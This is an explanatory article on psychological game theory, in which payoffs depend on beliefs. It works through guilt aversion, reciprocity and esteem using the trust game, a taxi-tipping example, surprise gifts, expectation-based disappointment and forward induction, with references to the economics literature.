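# Psychological Game Theory: Guilt Aversion, Reciprocity, Esteem and Other Payoffs That Depend on Beliefs

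## Players, payoffs and beliefs about beliefs

Psychological game theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several people do. In an ordinary game, how well off each person ends up depends only on what happens, while in a psychological game it also depends on beliefs, such as what a person expected or what she thinks another person expected of her. Economists have worked on the subject since the late 1980s because many familiar motives depend on beliefs in this way. Three have drawn the most attention. Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving people less than they expected to get, as when a passenger tips a driver to avoid disappointing him. Reciprocity is the wish to be kind to those whose intentions seem kind and unkind to those whose intentions seem unkind. Esteem, or image concern, means caring about what others believe one has done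 or what kind of person they believe one is, as when a worker wants her boss to think she is honest.

### The trust game

The trust game, which economists have often used to study guilt, can illustrate most of the basic vocabulary. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, a survey of the field by Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), presents a two-player version. The truster moves first. If he declines to trust, the game ends and each player gets 5. If he trusts, the trustee chooses between sharing, which gives each player 10, and grabbing, which gives her 14 and him nothing.

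| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 5 | 5 |
| Trust, then share | 10 | 10 |
| Trust, then grab | 0 | 14 |

The table and the order of moves together make up a game form, which specifies who can do what, in which order, and what each player receives at the end. The numbers in it are material payoffs, meaning money or goods. Economists use a separate quantity, utility, to represent everything a player cares about, including feelings. A player who cares only about money has a utility equal to her material payoff, but the game form doesn't specify what players care about. Two pairs of people can therefore play different games with the same game form because they care about different things.

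A player's best reply is the choice that gives her the highest utility, given what she believes the others will do. If she is unsure what they will do, it is the choice with the highest average utility, weighting each possibility by its probability. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the rest. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of choices from which no player has an incentive to deviate alone.

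Suppose both players of the trust game care only about money. If the truster trusts, the trustee grabs, because grabbing pays him 14 rather than 10. The truster can foresee this, so he keeps his 5 rather than trust and get 0. No trust is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, and each player gets 5 even though both could have had 10.

This reasoning depends on the truster forecasting the trustee correctly. Equilibrium always involves a strong assumption of this kind. In many situations, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) see little compelling reason to expect players to coordinate on an equilibrium (*Dynamic psychological games*). An obvious example is two strangers who play once, anonymously, in a laboratory.

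### First-order and second-order beliefs

A real truster is seldom certain that the trustee will share. Let q be the probability he assigns to sharing. Trusting then brings him 10 with probability q and nothing otherwise, an average of 10q, which beats a sure 5 only if q is above one half. His q is a first-order belief, a belief about what somebody will do. It can also be expressed as an amount of money, since a truster with a q of 0.8 expects to get 8 on average.

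The trustee cannot see q, but she can guess it. Suppose she underestimates it at 0.6, and so thinks he expects 6. That is her second-order belief, a belief about his first-order belief. It can be wrong even when his forecast is right, because it is about his belief rather than what she will do.

The guess doesn't matter to a trustee who cares only about money, because grabbing pays her 14 and sharing pays her 10 whether he expected 8, 6 or nothing. It matters if she minds letting him down, because how far she lets him down depends on how much he expected.

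Payoffs can also depend on higher levels of belief. Dhami, Wei and al-Nowaihi (2016), in *Public goods games and psychological utility*, describe a taxi passenger who may be tipping only to avoid an unpleasant argument. The driver may suspect this, and the passenger may mind the suspicion. This example involves four levels of belief. The driver expects a tip, the passenger has a belief about that expectation, the driver has a belief about how far the passenger's belief motivated the tip, and the passenger has a belief about the driver's view and cares about it. Dhami and colleagues point out that each extra level is harder to reason through, and that whether anyone reasons this far is an empirical question. The simplest kind of guilt requires only two levels.

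### What to tip a taxi driver

The survey by Battigalli and Dufwenberg opens with a traveller called Tipper, who takes a cab from the airport in a foreign country. She has M in her wallet and chooses a tip t, anywhere from 0 to M. The driver gets t, she keeps M − t, and the two have no further dealings. The driver has no choice to make. He does expect a certain tip, though, and τ (tau) stands for the amount. Tipper feels a pang of guilt if she gives him less, so her utility is

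(M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0)

The first part is the money she keeps. The expression max(τ − t, 0) is the amount by which her tip falls short of what the driver expected, or zero if she gives that much or more. The number θ (theta) measures how sensitive she is to this shortfall. If θ is 2, leaving him one unit short feels as bad to her as losing two units of her own money.

Her best tip follows from looking at one unit at a time. As long as she is below τ, adding a unit to the tip costs her 1 and spares her θ worth of guilt. If θ is above 1 the trade is worth making, and it stays worth making until she reaches τ. Beyond τ there is no guilt left to spare, so every further unit is a plain loss. She therefore tips exactly what the driver expects. If θ is below 1, guilt is always cheaper than money and she tips nothing, whatever he expects. (At exactly 1 she is indifferent among all tips from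 0 to τ.)

Dhami and colleagues describe a passenger who travels between city A, where a tip is an insult, and city B, where drivers expect a publicly known percentage of the fare. Suppose Tipper takes a taxi in each city, and τ is 0 in city A and 5 in city B. She has 20 in her wallet and a θ of 2, the value that Battigalli and Dufwenberg chose for an earlier version of the taxi story in their 2009 paper.

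| Tip | Tipper keeps | Driver gets | Her utility in city A (he expects 0) | Her utility in city B (he expects 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | 17 | 13 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Leaving nothing is her best choice in city A and the worst of the four in city B. Yet the money is the same in both places: she keeps 20 and he gets 0. All that differs is what the driver had in mind when she got into the car. (The formula leaves out the insult. A driver who expects nothing is enough to make nothing the right tip.)

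Plain generosity would not produce this pattern. Someone who valued each unit in the driver's pocket at a fixed rate would tip the same amount in both cities. Treating guilt as one more item in an ordinary list of payoffs doesn't help much either, because the deduction for guilt has to change with the driver's expectation, which depends in turn on what passengers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry counts feeling guilt among the possible consequences of a game, alongside prizes such as money. For city B alone, one could subtract 10 from the payoff for leaving no tip, but that deduction would be wrong in city A and wherever drivers expect 3.

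Both customs can last because tips depend on what drivers expect, and what drivers expect depends on the tips they get. In city B drivers expect 5, and passengers like Tipper know this and give 5, so the expectation is correct. In city A the same passengers give nothing, as drivers there expect. With θ above 1, any tip from 0 to the whole wallet is an equilibrium if the driver expects it and Tipper knows that he does, so the monetary payoffs alone do not determine the tip.

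Tipper does not know τ, so she acts on her second-order belief, her guess at what the driver expects. If she guesses 5 and he expects 8, she tips 5 and feels no guilt, but he is disappointed. The rule that she tips what she thinks he expects needs a small adjustment when her guess is spread over several amounts. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to expect 2 or 6. The first two units of the tip are sure to reduce his disappointment. Each unit after that, up to 6, does so only half the time, so it spares her θ/2 of guilt on average and is worth giving only if θ is above 2. A Tipper with a θ of 3 therefore gives 6, while one with a θ of 1.5 stops at 2, even though they have the same beliefs about the driver and both dislike disappointing him enough to pay to avoid it.

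In purely monetary terms, the taxi ride is a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. Dhami and colleagues note that the dictator game contains no strategic interaction. Experimenters value it for that reason, since the giver has no reason to expect a return or fear revenge.

### Where the idea came from

Psychological game theory grew partly out of an old puzzle about surprise. A teacher promises a test on a day when the pupils will not expect it, and the pupils try to work out which day that could be. Whether the teacher keeps the promise depends on the day she picks and on what the pupils believe that morning. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1988), in *Information Dependent Games*, used a version of the puzzle to prove that common sense cannot be common knowledge (something that everybody knows, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on).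 They regarded the games in their title as a by-product. In another version of the puzzle, a judge sentences a prisoner to hang on a day he does not expect. Geanakoplos (1996), in *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games*, treated this version explicitly as a game with payoffs that may depend on beliefs.

A year after Gilboa and Schmeidler, John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published the general framework in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989). In their games, a player's utility depends on the outcome and on the player's beliefs before play begins. They showed that many standard techniques still work in these games, but left it to others to say which emotions people have and how to model them. Rabin (1993) did this for reciprocity in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. He started from an ordinary table of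 money payoffs, which he called the material game, and combined it with general assumptions about how people respond to kindness and unkindness to derive the psychological game. His method works for any two-player game with a finite number of actions, so economists could apply it to a wage bargain or a monopolist's price without specifying new emotions for each case.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) gave guilt a similar treatment in *Guilt in Games*. They distinguished simple guilt, which is Tipper's kind, from guilt from blame, which is a player's dislike of having another player think she meant to let him down. The paper rests on their wider framework, published only in 2009 in *Dynamic psychological games*. That framework relaxed several restrictions of the 1989 model, including the rule that only a player's own beliefs from before the start of the game can affect her utility. This rule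 doesn't suit the trust game, because a trustee who sees the truster take the risk learns something about what he expects, and her guilt should depend on what she believes now rather than what she believed before he moved.

Douglas Bernheim's 1994 model of social conformity included esteem by giving people a utility that depends on what others conclude about them. It made no reference to psychological games, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg drew the connection afterwards. Later still, Kwiatkowska and other computer scientists built methods for solving psychological games into PRISM-games, a program for checking how systems of several interacting agents will behave, and tried them on human behaviour in traffic.

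## How a psychological game differs from an ordinary one

Tipper's best tip depended on what the driver expected, but the rules of a taxi ride do not include that expectation. Economists account for it by adding an input to the utility function.

### Utility over end points and beliefs

Any complete way of playing a game form leads to an end point, such as trust followed by sharing. In an ordinary game, a player has one utility number for each end point. With z standing for the end point, her utility is

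u(z)

In a psychological game it is

u(z, b)

where b lists what the players believe about how the game will go. Two plays that end at the same z can then give her different utilities because b differs. In their 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg let b contain the first-order beliefs of every player, herself included, both at the start and as they change during play. This is enough for almost every belief-dependent motive that economists have modelled. The main exception is guilt from blame, which involves a higher level of belief. Simple guilt is covered, because the driver's expectation is a first-order belief even though Tipper has to guess it.

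An ordinary utility function can include altruism or a dislike of inequality, because both depend only on who ends up with what. Suppose an altruistic trustee values each unit the truster gets at half a unit of her own, while an inequality-averse trustee loses 0.3 for every unit of difference between her payoff and the truster's. The table compares them with a trustee who feels simple guilt and has a θ of 1.

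| End point | Altruistic trustee | Inequality-averse trustee | Guilt-averse trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trust, then share | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Trust, then grab | 14 | 9.8 | 14 minus what the truster expected |

The altruistic and inequality-averse trustees share regardless of what the truster expected. The guilt-averse trustee shares only if he expected more than 4, because her last payoff depends on his expectation. Ordinary utilities still explain a good deal. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review many experiments and conclude that concern for other people's payoffs accounts well for gifts in dictator games, the rejection of low offers in bargaining, and cooperation between strangers.

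Beliefs also appear in ordinary games when players lack some fact about each other. An employer may be unsure how able an applicant is, and the applicant may wonder what the employer thinks. In their 2009 paper, Battigalli and Dufwenberg explain why these beliefs differ from those in a psychological game. The modeller supplies beliefs about ability at the outset, as part of the description of the game, just like the payoffs. The beliefs in b are about what people will choose, so the modeller has to derive them together with the choices.

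### Flowers or chocolates

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti opened their 1989 paper with a game in which only one person makes a choice. She can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes either gift, but she enjoys surprising him, so she wants to send whichever he thinks less likely. Their example has no numbers, but suppose he assigns probability p to flowers, and she gets a utility of 1 − p from sending flowers and p from sending chocolates.

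This game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which every player makes a definite choice. If she sent flowers in equilibrium, his belief would be correct, so p would be 1. Flowers would then give her 0 and chocolates would give her 1, so flowers would not be her best reply. If she sent chocolates in equilibrium, p would be 0 and flowers would be better.

She could also choose at random, sending flowers with probability p, which he again believes correctly. If p is above one half, chocolates are better and she has no reason to send flowers, while the reverse holds if p is below one half. The gifts are equally good only when p is exactly one half, so the only equilibrium is an even chance of each.

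This can't happen in an ordinary game with one active player and a finite number of choices. Each choice gives the player a fixed utility, so at least one choice has the highest utility, and making that choice is a pure equilibrium. Therefore, no fixed utilities for flowers and chocolates could reproduce the example.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg interpret the even chance as his belief about her, so she doesn't have to toss a coin. She may know that she is sending flowers, as long as he thinks it equally likely that she isn't. Their 2009 paper also adapts another example from 1989, in which Bob can act boldly or timidly while Ann looks on. Being bold is dangerous, but worth it if she expects it of him. If a is the probability she assigns to his being bold, he gets 2 − a from being bold and 3(1 − a) from being timid. When a is 1, these payoffs are 1 and 0, so he is bold, as she expects. When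 a is 0, they are 2 and 3, so he is timid, as she expects. When a is one half, both are 1.5, which gives a third equilibrium. In an ordinary game with one active player, a tie would make every mixture of the two choices an equilibrium, but here only the even mixture is one.

### What players learn after the last move

Information that arrives after the last move cannot affect choices in an ordinary game, because nobody has a move left in which to use it and the utilities at the end points do not depend on it. Game theorists therefore usually leave it out of their diagrams. In a psychological game it can affect choices, because it can change what a player believes after the last move, and another player may care about those beliefs.

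In a variant of the trust game from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, the truster has a one-in-six chance of getting nothing even if the trustee shares, and when he gets nothing he never learns what she chose. If she dislikes being blamed and he is certain she will share, he will attribute any loss to bad luck and won't blame her for it. She therefore grabs, however much she dislikes blame, and his certainty turns out to be mistaken. As a result, the game has no equilibrium in which he is correctly certain that she will share.

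Suppose instead that the truster always finds out what the trustee chose. The moves and the money are the same as before, but grabbing now brings blame, and a trustee who dislikes blame enough will share. The economist Steven Tadelis ran trust games with and without this disclosure and found that it affected behaviour. Similarly, when people roll a die in private and earn the number they report, their reports change if an observer can see the true roll.

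### Disappointment and one's own plans

A player's own expectations can affect her utility too, and they depend partly on what she plans to do. In an example from the same survey, she can stay with a sure amount x, somewhere between 0 and 1, or bet on an even chance of 2 or 0. The bet pays 1 on average. She dislikes getting less than she expected, so her utility is

money − θ · max(expected money − money, 0)

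This is close to Tipper's formula, but it measures the shortfall against her own expectation. She expects x if she plans to stay and 1 if she plans to bet. Suppose x is 0.6 and θ is 2.

| Her plan | What she expects | Utility if she stays | Average utility if she bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bet | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

If she planned to stay, staying gives her the 0.6 she expected. Betting would give her 2 half the time. The other half, she would get nothing, fall 0.6 short of what she expected and lose 1.2 in disappointment. Betting therefore averages 0.4, so she stays.

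If she planned to bet, she expects 1. A win gives her a utility of 2, while a loss leaves her 1 short and disappointment lowers her utility to −2, so betting averages 0. Switching to the sure 0.6 would leave her 0.4 short, for a utility of 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2, so she bets.

Each plan is rational once she has made it, and changing her mind would leave her strictly worse off. In an ordinary decision, two choices can both be best only if they tie. By the same comparisons, staying is a rational plan if x is at least 2/(2 + θ), and betting is one if x is at most (2 + θ)/(2 + 2θ). When θ is 2, both are rational for any x from 0.5 to about 0.67.

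The first plan is better for her, since it gives her 0.6 and the second gives her 0. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who developed a closely related theory of loss aversion, call any plan that a person would carry out a "personal equilibrium". They call the best such plan, which in this case is staying, the "preferred personal equilibrium".

Sometimes no definite plan is rational. Suppose that x is 0.5, θ is 4, and she is disappointed only by the part of a shortfall above 0.5. If she plans to stay, she expects 0.5, so losing the bet would not disappoint her. Betting is then worth 1 on average and staying only 0.5. If she plans to bet, she expects 1, and disappointment would lower her payoff by 2 if she lost, so the bet is worth 0 on average and staying is worth 0.5. Each plan makes the other choice better, as with the flowers and chocolates, except that the expectations are now her own.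 The only rational plan is to choose each option with probability one half.

Fear of disappointment can also make a player give up money that no other player could keep from him. In another version of the trust game, from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 paper, the truster gets nothing if he stays out. If he trusts, the two have 4 to divide. The trustee can take 3 and leave him 1, or let him decide. He can then split the money evenly or reward her with 3 and keep 1.

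Suppose his θ is 8 and he thinks she is as likely to let him decide as to take 3. If he plans to split, he expects 1.5. If she then takes 3, he gets 1, which is 0.5 less than he expected, so his utility is 1 − 8 × 0.5 = −3. If she lets him decide, he gets 2. The average is −0.5, which is worse than staying out. His best plan is to reward her, because he then gets 1 whatever she does and can't be disappointed. But he knows that when the moment came he would rather split, so he stays out and gives up a sure gain of 1.

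### What the 1989 model left out

The 1989 framework let payoffs depend only on a player's own beliefs about the others before play began. It could model the flowers example, but not the disappointed gambler or the trustee who fears blame. Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it to include beliefs that change during play, as well as other people's beliefs and plans.

They included other people's beliefs for two reasons. The first is that some social rewards consist of what other people believe. In one of their examples, an unemployed woman cares what her neighbour, whose taxes help fund her benefits, concludes about her from watching how hard she looks for work. The second is that including these beliefs simplifies the mathematics. A trustee's guilt can depend on what the truster actually expected, and the trustee then averages over her guesses about that expectation. The alternative is to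 put the guesses into her utility, which leads to the same choices.

Other people's plans matter because they affect what those people expect. Suppose the truster could throw away his 10 after the trustee shared. If he planned to do so, he would expect to end up with nothing, so the trustee would not let him down by grabbing. A trustee who feels simple guilt should therefore care about the truster's plan, even if the truster never gets to carry it out.

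The main 2009 framework assumed that players always do what they planned and that everyone knows this. A player's own plan entered her utility only in an extension at the end of the paper. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, treated a plan as a player's belief about her own future behaviour, which may be wrong. Their framework can therefore describe someone who planned one thing and did another, and people who care about intentions need to distinguish the plan from the action. The 2019 paper also modelled time explicitly, so that anger, for example, can cool between periods.

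### Equilibrium and rationalizability

In an equilibrium of a psychological game, players must be right about both what the others will do and what they believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved that such an equilibrium exists whenever utilities change continuously with beliefs. Under their definition, players treat an unexpected move as a slip and do not change their views of what the others believe.

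These are strong assumptions. In equilibrium, the woman with the gifts can never fool a man who was confident he would get chocolates, though most successful surprises surely happen this way. Battigalli and colleagues object that economists usually assume correct beliefs without serious justification, and recommend using other methods alongside equilibrium.

One of these is rationalizability, which assumes that players are rational, believe the others are rational, believe the others believe this, and so on. Their beliefs have to be consistent with this assumption, but they may be wrong. Both flowers and chocolates are rationalizable gifts, because the woman may think the man expects the other one. Rationalizability therefore doesn't predict which gift she will choose.

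In the trust game it can be more decisive than equilibrium. Suppose the truster cares only about money and the trustee feels simple guilt with a θ of 1. If q is again the probability he assigns to sharing, grabbing gives her 14 − 10q and sharing gives her 10, so she is indifferent when q is 0.4. On the 2009 definition there are three equilibria:

- he trusts, and both are certain that she would share;
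- he doesn't trust, and both are certain that she would grab;
- he doesn't trust, and both put the chance of sharing at 0.4.

Even if we drop the assumption of correct beliefs, the trustee can reason from his decision to trust her. He gave up a sure 5, which was rational only if he expected at least 5 from her. Guilt from grabbing would therefore lower her payoff by at least 5, to 9 at most, so she shares. If he can follow this reasoning, he trusts her. Game theorists use the term forward induction for inferring what a player must have been thinking from his earlier move. Here it leaves only the equilibrium with trust and sharing.

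The argument works for any θ above 0.8. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the trustee would share if she thought the truster was certain she would, but she can't infer that certainty from his trust alone. Less guilt is enough if the truster has several investments to choose from. In a game that Battigalli and Dufwenberg analyse, he can take a sure 1 or make an investment that gives each player 2 if the trustee shares and gives her the whole 4 if she grabs. Forward induction then requires a θ above 2. A lower θ is enough if he can instead choose among ten investments, which give each player 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2 if she shares.

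Choosing the smallest investment makes sense only if he is at least 91% sure that she will share, and a trustee with a θ above 1.1 who realises this will share. He can therefore count on getting 1.1, so choosing the next investment up makes sense only if he is at least 92% sure of getting 1.2. The same reasoning continues up the list, and he chooses the largest investment. Both players have to follow a long chain of reasoning to reach this result, so it is less convincing as a prediction of behaviour than as a piece of logic.

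Even the short argument requires the truster to know how strongly the trustee feels guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that this may be unrealistic, except perhaps among family or friends. The trustee also has to see his trust as deliberate. If she thinks it was a mistake, she may conclude that he had planned to stay out and had therefore expected 5. Under the 2019 approach, grabbing would then leave him 5 short of what he expected, and with a θ of 1 she would still share. Under the 2009 assumption, she must treat his trust as planned, even in an equilibrium where both are certain that she would grab, so she concludes that he expected nothing. The equilibria without trust depend on that assumption.

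If the trustee cares about reciprocity instead of guilt, forward induction does not always determine what she will do. Battigalli and colleagues suggest self-confirming equilibrium for people who play a game many times, in which players' beliefs only have to agree with what they have observed. This concept suits stable patterns of behaviour better than a single meeting between strangers.

### Language-based games

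*Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) takes a different approach, in which a player's utility depends on all the statements in some chosen language that are true of a situation. The player can prefer one situation to another only if the language can express the difference. If the language covers only what people do, the result is an ordinary game. Adding statements about what people believe turns it into a psychological game.

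A language can also be deliberately coarse. Bob wants to propose to Alice, but only if it will be a surprise. In the simplest version, the language describes her expectations only by whether she is certain he will propose. Bob gets 1 if he proposes and she isn't certain he will, or if he postpones and she is certain he will propose. Otherwise he gets 0.

If she assigns a proposal any probability below 1, she does not believe it in this sense, so he should propose for certain. In equilibrium she would then be certain of it, and he should postpone. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even if he chooses at random. The flowers game had one because his surprise faded gradually as he became more confident, so the gifts were equally good at a probability of one half. Bob's utility jumps when she becomes certain, and the 2009 existence proof does not cover such jumps. Bjorndahl and colleagues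 show that rationalizable choices still exist under mild conditions. They also think people often sort their expectations into a few levels such as "unlikely" or "certain". If so, smooth formulas like Tipper's are approximations.

The language can also include the names of actions. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people cooperated at different rates depending on whether the experimenter called the game "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". In another experiment, John List gave one person in each pair $10 and the other $5. When the people with $10 could only give, about 70% gave something. When they could also take a dollar from the other person, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar.

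Utilities based only on the final division of money cannot explain either result. But the results don't show that utility depends on beliefs, because people may react directly to the words or the available options. A new name or option may also change what people think others expect of them, and only measuring those beliefs could distinguish between the explanations.

### Could an ordinary game do the same work?

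Some economists argue that the new framework is unnecessary because any psychological game can be rewritten as an ordinary one. A common method is to give a fictitious move to the person whose beliefs matter. In the flowers example, the man would report the probability he assigns to flowers and receive a reward that is highest, on average, when he reports honestly. The woman's utility would depend on his report instead of his belief. This is an ordinary game with two active players. In its equilibrium, he reports one half and she is again equally likely to send either gift. Kolpin's *Equilibrium refinement in psychological games* (1992) took a related approach to the games of the 1989 paper by having players choose their beliefs.

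In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg accept that such translations can be useful because they make familiar techniques available. They regard Kolpin's article as a pioneering proof of concept but find its assumptions too convoluted to be practical. The article also covers only the 1989 games, and they know of no proof that every interesting psychological game has an ordinary equivalent. Their main reply is that the translation misdescribes the situation, since the man makes no report and receives no reward. An experimenter who paid him for a report would be running a different experiment.

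Once the beliefs b are fixed, a psychological game of this form can be translated into an ordinary game without adding players. u(z, b) then depends only on z, so each equilibrium of the psychological game is also an equilibrium of some ordinary game. But different beliefs produce different ordinary games, as with the taxi rides in cities A and B, and none of these games explains where the beliefs come from.

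Some models of reciprocity instead explain the same behaviour by players' uncertainty about one another's characters, without belief-dependent utility. Battigalli and Dufwenberg agree that this works in some cases, but point out that it cannot explain why information arriving after the last move would change behaviour. The dispute can therefore be tested empirically, and Tadelis's results favour psychological games.

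A more basic objection comes from economists who think that preferences should be inferred only from choices. On this view, called revealed preference, beliefs can't be observed and are just part of a mathematical description of what people choose, so a theory should not make them something people care about. Battigalli and Dufwenberg reply that people know from introspection that they have beliefs and use language to tell each other about them. They compare the objection to behaviourism, the programme of studying only outward behaviour, which psychologists have largely abandoned.

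Another reply accepts more of the objection. Experimenters can pay people to guess what others will do, and pay others to guess those guesses. Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy did this in 2000, in the first experiment designed to test a prediction of psychological game theory. A paid guess is a choice, so even a strict follower of revealed preference has some reason to accept it as evidence. Some predictions can be tested without collecting guesses, including those about what players learn after the last move.

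Measuring beliefs is still difficult. Experimenters have to decide whether to ask about them before or after people choose, and the payment rules that best reward honest answers can be hard to understand. Without good measurements, someone could explain almost any tip by supposing that the passenger had whatever belief about the driver would lead to it.

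## Guilt aversion: the cost of letting someone down

If any belief could affect utility in any way, a theory of belief-dependent motives would be impossible to test. A model of guilt therefore has to specify which belief matters and how much. For their 2007 model, Battigalli and Dufwenberg started from the work of the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton, who argued in 1994 that people typically feel guilty when they harm or distress someone they have a relationship with. The psychologists also argued that people who feel guilty towards someone "for failing to live up to their expectations" will change their behaviour to avoid the guilt. The 2007 model keeps the role of expectations but doesn't require a relationship, so a passenger can feel guilty towards a driver she will never see again.

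### Simple guilt in the trust game

Tipper's formula for the taxi ride is a special case of simple guilt. In general, a player's utility is

own material payoff − θ · max(what the other expected to get − what the other gets, 0)

The other player's expectation is the average payoff he forecast before play began. The 2007 version counts only the part of the shortfall that the player could have prevented, since she can't be guilty of what chance or somebody else did. This sometimes lowers her guilt but never changes her best choice, because she can't control the rest of the shortfall.

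In the trust game, sharing gives the trustee 10 and grabbing gives her 14 − θ · 10q, where q is again the probability the truster gave to sharing. She therefore shares when

θ · 10q > 4

In other words, her guilt has to outweigh the extra 4 she could get by grabbing.

| Trustee's θ | She shares if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | (never shares) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 |

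With a θ of 0.3, her guilt can't exceed 3, so she grabs even if he was certain she would share. She doesn't know q, so she has to use her average guess of it, given that he trusted her. Unlike in the taxi example, the spread of her guesses doesn't matter, because grabbing always disappoints him by the full amount he expected.

If θ is above 0.4, the players' expectations can be self-fulfilling. When both are certain that she will share, guilt makes her share. When both are certain that she will grab, grabbing would disappoint nobody, so she would grab and he stays out. Both would be better off if they expected her to share, but the expectation that she will grab can last because she never gets a chance to prove it wrong. A promise to share might move them to the better outcome by raising his expectation.

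Battigalli and Dufwenberg proved a general version of this result for game forms without chance moves. If every alternative to an outcome gives at least one player less, and all the players are sensitive enough to guilt, the game has an equilibrium that leads to that outcome. Sharing meets the first condition, but so does grabbing, because both alternatives to grabbing give the trustee less than 14.

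Grabbing could be an equilibrium outcome if the truster feels guilt too and both players expect him to trust and her to grab. She then expects 14. Staying out would give him 5 but leave her with 9 less than she expected, so if his θ is above 5/9, he trusts her even though he knows she will keep everything. She feels no guilt because he expected nothing. Guilt aversion therefore supports whatever the players expect of each other, whether or not it is fair.

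### What the trustee can infer from trust

Forward induction removes some of this freedom by letting the trustee learn from the truster's move. Dufwenberg (1996) applied the idea to marriage. In his model, some couples never marry, some marry and divorce, and some stay together for life. Under certain conditions, however, agreeing to marry signals such strong trust that the other spouse would feel too guilty to leave. Dufwenberg later called this reasoning psychological forward induction. In the trust game it has four premises:

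1. The truster is rational and cares only about his own money, so he trusts only if he expects at least 5.
2. The trustee believes this about him and sees his trust as deliberate.
3. Her θ is above 4/5, so disappointing him by 5 or more would cost her over 4 in guilt.
4. The truster believes that premises 2 and 3 are true.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that she shares if he trusts her. Premise 4 is needed to show that he trusts her.

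The first premise is probably the weakest, because people can have reasons to trust other than expecting money back. An altruist would like the fact that trust raises the players' combined payoff from 10 to at least 14. Suppose the truster values each unit the trustee gets at half a unit of his own. Staying out is then worth 7.5 to him, while trusting is worth 15 if she shares and 7 if she grabs. He is only 0.5 worse off if she grabs than if he stays out, so he trusts if q is above 1/16, and may expect little more than 0.6 from her. A trustee who thought he was like this could infer very little from his trust about how much he expects, and the argument would work only if θ were above 6.4, instead of 0.8.

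Premise 2 fails if she takes his trust for a mistake, and premise 4 fails if he doesn't know her θ.

Experimenters have tested premise 2 in the lost wallet game. A finder can keep a sum of money or give it up by returning a wallet, and the owner then chooses a reward. The more the finder gives up, the larger the reward he must have expected, so a guilt-averse owner should pay more. Dufwenberg and Gneezy found in 2000 that the size of the sum did not affect the reward. In *Testing Psychological Forward Induction in the Lost Wallet Game*, Servátka and Woods tried to explain this result by checking whether owners update their beliefs. In the published version, *Testing Psychological Forward Induction and the Updating of Beliefs* (Woods and Servátka, 2016), they compared owners who knew what the finder had done with owners who did not, and found that owners update their beliefs when they learn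 of the finder's choice.

People therefore seem to infer something from being trusted. They may notice that the finder gave something up but not think much about the amount, or they may consider the amount but feel too little guilt to pay more.

### When players don't know each other's θ

Battigalli and Dufwenberg assumed in 2007 that everyone knows everyone else's θ, and called the assumption "clearly farfetched". In *Incomplete-Information Models of Guilt Aversion in the Trust Game* (2016), Attanasi, Battigalli and Manzoni point out that the assumption cannot be true in a laboratory, where experimenters draw their subjects at random from a population. In their models, players differ in how much guilt they feel and in what they believe about other people's guilt.

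An example from Attanasi and colleagues has two kinds of trustee. With the payoffs used here, low-guilt trustees have a θ below 0.4 and grab no matter how much the truster expected, while high-guilt trustees have a θ above 0.8. Trusters' estimates of the proportion of high-guilt trustees range from 0 to 1. Suppose that high-guilt trustees share. A truster then trusts if he thinks they make up more than half of all trustees. A high-guilt trustee who sees him trust can infer that he expects more than 5, so she does share.

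In this equilibrium, optimistic trusters trust and pessimistic ones stay out. Some optimists meet a low-guilt trustee and lose everything. Yet all the trusters reason correctly from their beliefs, and all the trustees have the same kind of utility function. A mixture of trust, caution, sharing and grabbing in an experiment is therefore not evidence against guilt aversion.

Trustees with the same θ can also behave differently if they hold different beliefs about trusters' estimates. Suppose a trustee has a θ of 0.5, a value no truster had considered. She shares only if she thinks q is above 0.8. If she thinks trusters' estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she expects those who trust her to have estimates spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The average of these is 0.75, so she grabs. If she thinks all trusters' estimates are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, the average is 0.875, so she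 shares.

The model therefore predicts that, across many people, trustees who think the truster expects more will share more often. Attanasi and colleagues derive this correlation under mild assumptions about the population, and Gary Charness and Dufwenberg had already found it in an experiment on promises. Knowledge of θ also matters in practice. In an earlier experiment by Attanasi and other colleagues, telling both members of a pair about the preferences the researchers had measured changed the players' beliefs and choices.

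The models also differ in whether the truster can feel guilt. Assuming that he can't makes the mathematics simpler, and may suit a firm dealing with a worker. If both players come from the same population, it is natural to assume that they have the same feelings. Even so, Attanasi and colleagues think guilt may arise only in the trustee's role, because psychologists have found that the effects of an emotion depend on the situation.

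### Guilt from blame

A trustee with simple guilt feels bad about disappointing the truster even if he never finds out what she did. Guilt from blame depends on what he concludes about her intentions. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg define it in steps:

1. At the end of the game, measure how far the truster's payoff falls short of what he expected.
2. Work out how much of the shortfall the trustee could have prevented. This is how far she let him down.
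3. Go back to the start and ask how far she expected to let him down.
4. Return to the end and ask what he now believes the answer to step 3 was. This is how much he blames her.

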